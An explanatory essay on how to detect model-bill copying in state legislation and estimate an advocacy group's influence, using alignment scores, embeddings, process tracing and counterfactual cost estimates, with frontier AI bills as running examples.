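> **Model:** A large developer shall retain an independent auditor each year to assess compliance with its safety framework.
>
> **State A:** A large developer shall retain an independent auditor every two years to assess compliance with its safety framework.
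>
> **State B:** Once every twelve months, a company covered by this act must hire an outside firm to check whether it follows its published safety plan.

The model clause has 17 words, which make 15 overlapping sequences of three words, from "a large developer" to "its safety framework". State A kept the first eight words, which contain six of these sequences, and the last seven, which contain five. Its law therefore reproduces 11 of the 15 sequences, or 73%.

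For the alignment score, State A's 15 matching words add 45 points. The mismatch between "each" and "every" subtracts 2 points, the unmatched word "two" subtracts 3, and the mismatch between "year" and "years" subtracts 2 because this calculation does not reduce words to their roots. The total is 38, compared with 51 for an exact copy.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's three-word sequences found in the law | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
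| Best alignment score | 38 | 3 |
| How often companies need an audit | Every two years | Every year |

State B's best alignment scores only as high as a single matching word, yet State B adopted the yearly audit the group wanted. State A copied the group's wording but halved the number of audits.

New Jersey bills open with "Be it enacted by the Senate and General Assembly of the State of New". Without the discount for standard phrases, those 14 words would score 42 points against another bill that began the same way, more than State A's audit clause. Linder and colleagues apply the discount by multiplying each score by one minus the passage's average similarity to the random sample. If that average were 0.6 for the opening formula and 0.1 for the audit clause, the scores would become about 17 and 34.

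### What the large searches found

Aligning every bill with every other bill would take too much computing. *The Legislative Influence Detector* (Burgess, Giraudy and colleagues, 2016) used a search engine to pick likely candidates and aligned only those. It found 45,405 cases of text shared between state bills and 14,137 between a model bill and a state bill.

Linder and colleagues used the same collection of about 500,000 state bills, most of them from 2008 to 2015, and compared each bill with the 500 most similar ones. Half of their 225 million alignments scored 18 or less, the score for six matching words. A long clause on renewable energy tax credits shared by New Jersey and North Carolina bills scored 388, and only about 43,000 alignments scored above 1,000.

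They tested the scores against lists of related bills compiled by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Two bills with a score well above 100 were very likely to be on the same list, but most pairs on the same list scored far lower. A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills propose similar policies, while a low one is weak evidence that they don't. Alignment was only slightly better than cosine similarity at identifying pairs from the same list, scoring 0.17 against 0.15 on a measure where guessing would score 0.06.

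Garrett and Jansa (2015), in *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks*, asked whether states copy laws from each other or from interest groups. They studied laws on self-defence and on abortion coverage in health insurance, and linked each state to the earlier law or model bill that its own law most resembled. On both subjects, an interest group's model bill was the most central text in the resulting network. Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law had a cosine similarity of 0.948 with ALEC's model, according to their summary, *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*. Interest groups had promoted model bills on both subjects, so we can't infer from these results how common such copying is on other subjects.

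The widest search was a 2019 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, USA TODAY and The Arizona Republic, which compared more than 2,100 model bills with nearly a million bills, almost all introduced between 2010 and October 2018. The newspapers' software looked for shared strings of at least six words, then scored each pair out of 100 based on the length of the longest shared string and the number of shared strings of at least five and at least ten words. The reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more.

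The reporters found at least 10,000 copied bills, more than 2,100 of which became law. More than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry. The reporters estimated that another 10,000 bills with lower scores were probably copies too, and many groups never publish their models, so the true number must be higher.

The number of copied bills doesn't show how many legislators lobbyists persuaded. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, had his name on 72 copied bills, the most on the reporters' list, but he was the main sponsor of only one. Pennsylvania members often add their names after reading a short memo that leaves out the bill's text and author.

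### What language models add

Alignment misses paraphrases such as State B's clause. Newer software can turn a passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The political scientist Furnas proposed adding a comparison of embeddings to the alignment algorithm.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used embeddings to study 91 model policies on AI. The researchers split the policies into 1,854 overlapping passages of about 200 words and compared each passage with written definitions of 31 policy features. For each feature, they kept the closest passage in each policy. This method shows which subjects a model policy covers, but not whether anyone copied it. It may also mislead about a policy's position, because a clause that forbids audits can score about the same as one that requires them.

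*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for copying more directly, though in official advice to schools rather than in bills. It compared documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico and found that some states had reproduced model guidance from TeachAI, a nonprofit, almost word for word. The researchers counted shared word strings and used embeddings to find near-identical sentences, but they did not infer from these matches who had influenced whom. Acknowledgements, such as Wisconsin's note that it had "borrowed from" Washington, were better evidence of influence, but bills seldom include them.

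In the same study, two researchers coded every document and then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to check the results. It disputed 145 of their 1,080 judgments, and the researchers decided that it was right about 60 of them. The check was worth doing, but accepting every correction would have added more errors than it removed.

A language model with access to legislative databases can also do much of the searching. Loffredo and Yun (2025), in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*, built such an assistant for research on Congress. They warned that models can invent facts when answering from memory, so theirs looks up the records. Someone comparing two AI bills could ask a model to list who must do what under each, by when and with what penalty, and to quote the sentence that creates each duty so that a person can check it.

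Language models make copying easier to hide. DSSG's *Tracing Policy Ideas From Lobbyists Through State Legislatures* argued that its detection tool made influence harder to conceal, because a lobbyist would have to rewrite the text to escape it. A chatbot can now reword a model bill for each of 50 states in minutes. Similar wording could also appear with no lobbyist involved, if two legislators' offices ask the same chatbot for a bill on the same subject.

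### Three ways a match misleads

The model bill may instead have been copied from the law. Montana's right-to-compute law closely matches ALEC's model, but ALEC names the Montana law as its inspiration. It also credits a 2024 Utah law for its model act on state AI offices. A researcher who assumed every ALEC text was an original would wrongly credit ALEC with both laws. ALEC's self-defence model also came after a similar 2005 Florida law, so the score of 0.948 doesn't by itself rule out that Oklahoma's legislators worked from Florida's text.

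Publication dates help, but a group may circulate a draft privately before it publishes anything, as Workday did. A detail that only one possible source contains is better evidence. Ohio's right-to-compute bill includes the risk management duty that ALEC's model lacks, so at least that part probably came from Montana's text. Copied mistakes are useful for the same reason.

Two texts may also match because they share a source. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the Massachusetts frontier AI bill, S. 2630, reproduces California's text. New York's final law is also based on that text, so software would report a strong match between the Massachusetts bill and New York's law even if nobody in Massachusetts had read New York's law. Advocates who worked on New York's RAISE Act have a better claim to have influenced a Michigan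 bill, HB 4668, which is closer to the act's original version.

Sometimes similar bills come from a model bill that is secret. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws*, by Burgess, Giraudy and Adar, presents a system that groups bills with common wording and reconstructs the text they probably came from. The system can suggest what the model bill looked like but not who wrote it.

Finally, the words that matter may be the ones legislators rewrote. Montana's legislators changed the title of S.B. 212 from requiring "shutdown capabilities" for AI-controlled critical infrastructure to requiring "a risk management policy". The edit involved only six words, but an operator no longer has to be able to turn the system off. It must instead write a policy, which it can do after putting the system to use, and it can rely on a plan it already prepared under federal requirements.

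A group's provisions can also become law in a bill the group never followed. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* (2018) describes how the Affordable Care Act of 2010 passed under the number of a seven-page bill on mortgage help for service personnel, which grew to about 900 pages. Wilkerson and his co-authors compared the Act's sections with earlier bills to find where they came from. A group should therefore search for its provisions in everything the legislature passed, and in agency and university rules. A Wisconsin bill copied from a model bill on campus speech failed, but the state's university system adopted its ideas as rules.

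### Recording requests before the result

After a law passes, people tend to remember wanting what they got. A group can guard against this by writing a dated list of its requests before anyone introduces its bill or before it files a comment. The list should give the exact wording of each request, how much it matters and who else is asking for it. It should also include any existing text the group wants to keep, since a successful defense of a provision is easy to forget. A funder or another outsider can hold a copy.

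Once the final text is out, someone outside the group can score each request by asking whether companies will have to do what the group wanted. Here is an invented list for a frontier AI bill:

| Request | Weight | Others who asked | Final text | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | 5 | Nobody | Every two years | 2.5 |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | 3 | Four groups and the attorney general | 72 hours | 3 |
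| Protection for contractors who report dangers | 2 | A union | Employees only | 0 |

The group scored 5.5 points out of 10. The audit provision earned fewer points than the incident-reporting provision, but it is much better evidence of the group's influence because nobody else asked for it.

### Tracing how the words got there

Political scientists use "process tracing" to test claims about influence. They list the steps that must have happened if the claim is true, then look for evidence of each. For a model bill, the steps might be that the group behind it sent the text to an aide, the aide passed it to the official who drafts bills, and the wording appeared in the next version.

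The Center for Public Integrity found that kind of evidence in the Wisconsin case. On 1 March 2017 the office of Robin Vos, the Assembly speaker, emailed the legislature's drafting staff the model bill on campus speech, written by the Goldwater Institute, a conservative group, and asked for it to be "drafted as stated". The email shows when the copying took place and that the Wisconsin bill was copied from the model.

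Most evidence is weaker, and its value depends on how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a group's draft caused an audit amendment, then finds that an aide forwarded the draft to the bill's drafter the day before. If such an email would turn up 60% of the time when the draft had caused the amendment and 10% of the time when it hadn't, the chance that the claim is true rises to 72% (0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1)). If the aide forwarded every group's draft, so that the email would turn up 40% of the time even when the draft hadn't caused the amendment, the chance rises only to 39%.

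Interviews can fill gaps in the documents but are unreliable on their own. Reporters on the 2019 investigation interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half said they knew they had sponsored model legislation, and 20 said they didn't know the source or had written at least part of the bill. Five insisted that the bill was their own work, although several passages matched a model almost word for word. An interviewer should talk to opponents and committee staff as well as sponsors, and ask who influenced a clause before naming the group behind the model bill.

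### What would have happened otherwise

Even proof that a law was copied from a model bill does not show that the group behind the bill made a difference, because the legislator might have found similar text elsewhere. Teles and Schmitt (2011), in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, doubted that anyone can reliably measure the effect of a single campaign. They compared the campaigns for health care reform and for limits on greenhouse gas emissions in the United States. Both were large, well funded and years in the making, but Congress passed health care reform in 2010, while the emissions limits never reached the Senate floor. They wrote that the difference in outcome may have been mostly luck.

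They also argued that no single organisation causes a legislative success, and that opponents learn to counter methods that once worked. They advised funders to judge organisations over many years, by how well they adapt and whether policymakers take them seriously, and to judge a whole set of grants together. This takes an evaluator who knows the politics well and can allow for the bias in harsh judgments from rivals and kind ones from friends.

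Teles discussed luck again in an interview for *A shield not a sword*, by the consultancy Firetail. He compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, in which an advocate needs a bullet ready but mostly waits for the right chamber. As a result, he said, people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success". S.B. 53 is easy to overinterpret because it had three outside sponsors, a report from the governor's own experts and the support of a leading developer.

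Overlapping efforts also make credit hard to divide. If three groups campaign for a bill that needs only two of them to pass, the bill would still pass without any one group. Each group's separate effect is therefore zero, even though the bill would have failed if none of them had campaigned. If the bill needs all three, each group can truthfully say that the bill would have failed without it, and the credit claimed adds up to 300%.

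Economists sometimes divide the credit using the Shapley value. They consider every order in which the groups could have joined, and in each order they credit the group whose joining changes the result. This gives each group a third of the credit in both cases. The method is a fair way to share credit for the past but a poor guide to future spending, because funding a third group adds nothing if two are already enough.

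In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy*, consultants at Redstone Strategy Group disagreed with Teles and Schmitt. They cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that expert intuition is reliable only where events are fairly predictable and experts get long practice, and politics doesn't fit that description well. They proposed scoring nine conditions from 1 to 5, such as whether there is a strong coalition and whether powerful insiders support the change. An evaluator scores each condition twice, as it would be with the campaign and as it would be without it.

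The evaluator converts the scores into probabilities for three stages and multiplies them. If a proposal has an 80% chance of getting onto the agenda, a 50% chance of adoption after that and a 75% chance of proper implementation, its overall chance is 30%. The campaign's contribution is the difference between the overall chance with the campaign and without it. The Hewlett Foundation used this method to compare grants for clean electricity. In its top-ranked state, the consultants estimated that a stronger renewable energy requirement had about a 90% chance with the foundation's grants. They attributed 50 percentage points of that to the grants, which implies a chance of about 40% without them.

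The method's main benefit is that it makes evaluators state assumptions they would otherwise leave vague. But it averages the conditions within each stage, which can hide a fatal weakness. If four of the five adoption conditions are perfect but no powerful insider supports the bill, the average still looks strong, though the bill may have no chance. The average could hide a governor's veto threat in the same way. The consultants acknowledge large margins of error and mean the numbers to supplement judgment. Teles objects only to measurement that donors use as an audit, so the two sides are closer than they first appear.

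### An estimate and its weak points

Few funders of AI safety advocacy publish estimates of this kind, so the following example is entirely invented. A group spends $600,000 on a state frontier AI bill and cares mainly about its audit requirement. It makes four guesses:

| | With the group | Without the group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bill passes | 40% | 35% |
| Chance that the audit survives if it passes | 30% | 10% |
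| Chance of a law with an audit | 12% | 3.5% |

The group adds 8.5 percentage points. Dividing $600,000 by 0.085 gives about $7.1 million, the average cost of each additional audit law if the group could run many campaigns like this one. The next table changes one guess at a time.

| Changed assumption | Points added | Cost per expected audit law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | $7.1 million |
| Congress has a 50% chance of overriding the law before audits begin | 4.25 | $14.1 million |
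| Other groups would have pushed for the audit, so its chance of surviving without this group is 25% | 3.25 | $18.5 million |
| The demand for an audit provokes opponents, so the bill's chance of passing with the group is 20% | 2.5 | $24 million |

Each of these changes is plausible, and the last more than triples the cost. Combining two can raise it further. For example, if other groups would have pushed for the audit and Congress might also override the law, the cost reaches about $37 million. If the group's demand cut the bill's chance of passing to 10%, the campaign would make an audit law less likely than doing nothing would, and the state could also lose a useful law that had no audit requirement.

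The same care applies to money that other groups spent. If a coalition spends $3 million, including the group's $600,000, and raises an audit law's chance of passing from 1% to 12%, it spends about $27 million per expected law. The group could not claim all 11 points while counting only its own $600,000, which would give a misleadingly low figure of $5.5 million.

The same arithmetic works for comments. If a $15,000 comment raises the chance that an agency adopts quarterly incident counts from 25% to 35%, the cost is $150,000 per expected change. The bill could still be the better buy, because an audit law might reduce risk far more than quarterly counts would. A group has to estimate the value of each result before comparing them, and that estimate is usually the least certain number in the calculation.

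Estimates like these are more useful for finding the assumption that matters most than for ranking projects that differ by a factor of two. In this example the group should find out whether anyone else would fight for the audit before it spends more on the campaign. It can also record its forecasts and check them later. If it gives ten bills a 30% chance each, about three should pass.

No forecast record can test the "without" column directly, because nobody sees what would have happened if the group had not acted. A group that finds eight suitable states but has money for only four could get closer to a test by choosing the four at random and comparing the two sets afterwards. Eight states are too few to detect anything but a large effect, and legislators in the other four might copy the group's bill anyway. But random choice would stop the group from picking states where its bill was already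 likely to pass and then taking the credit.
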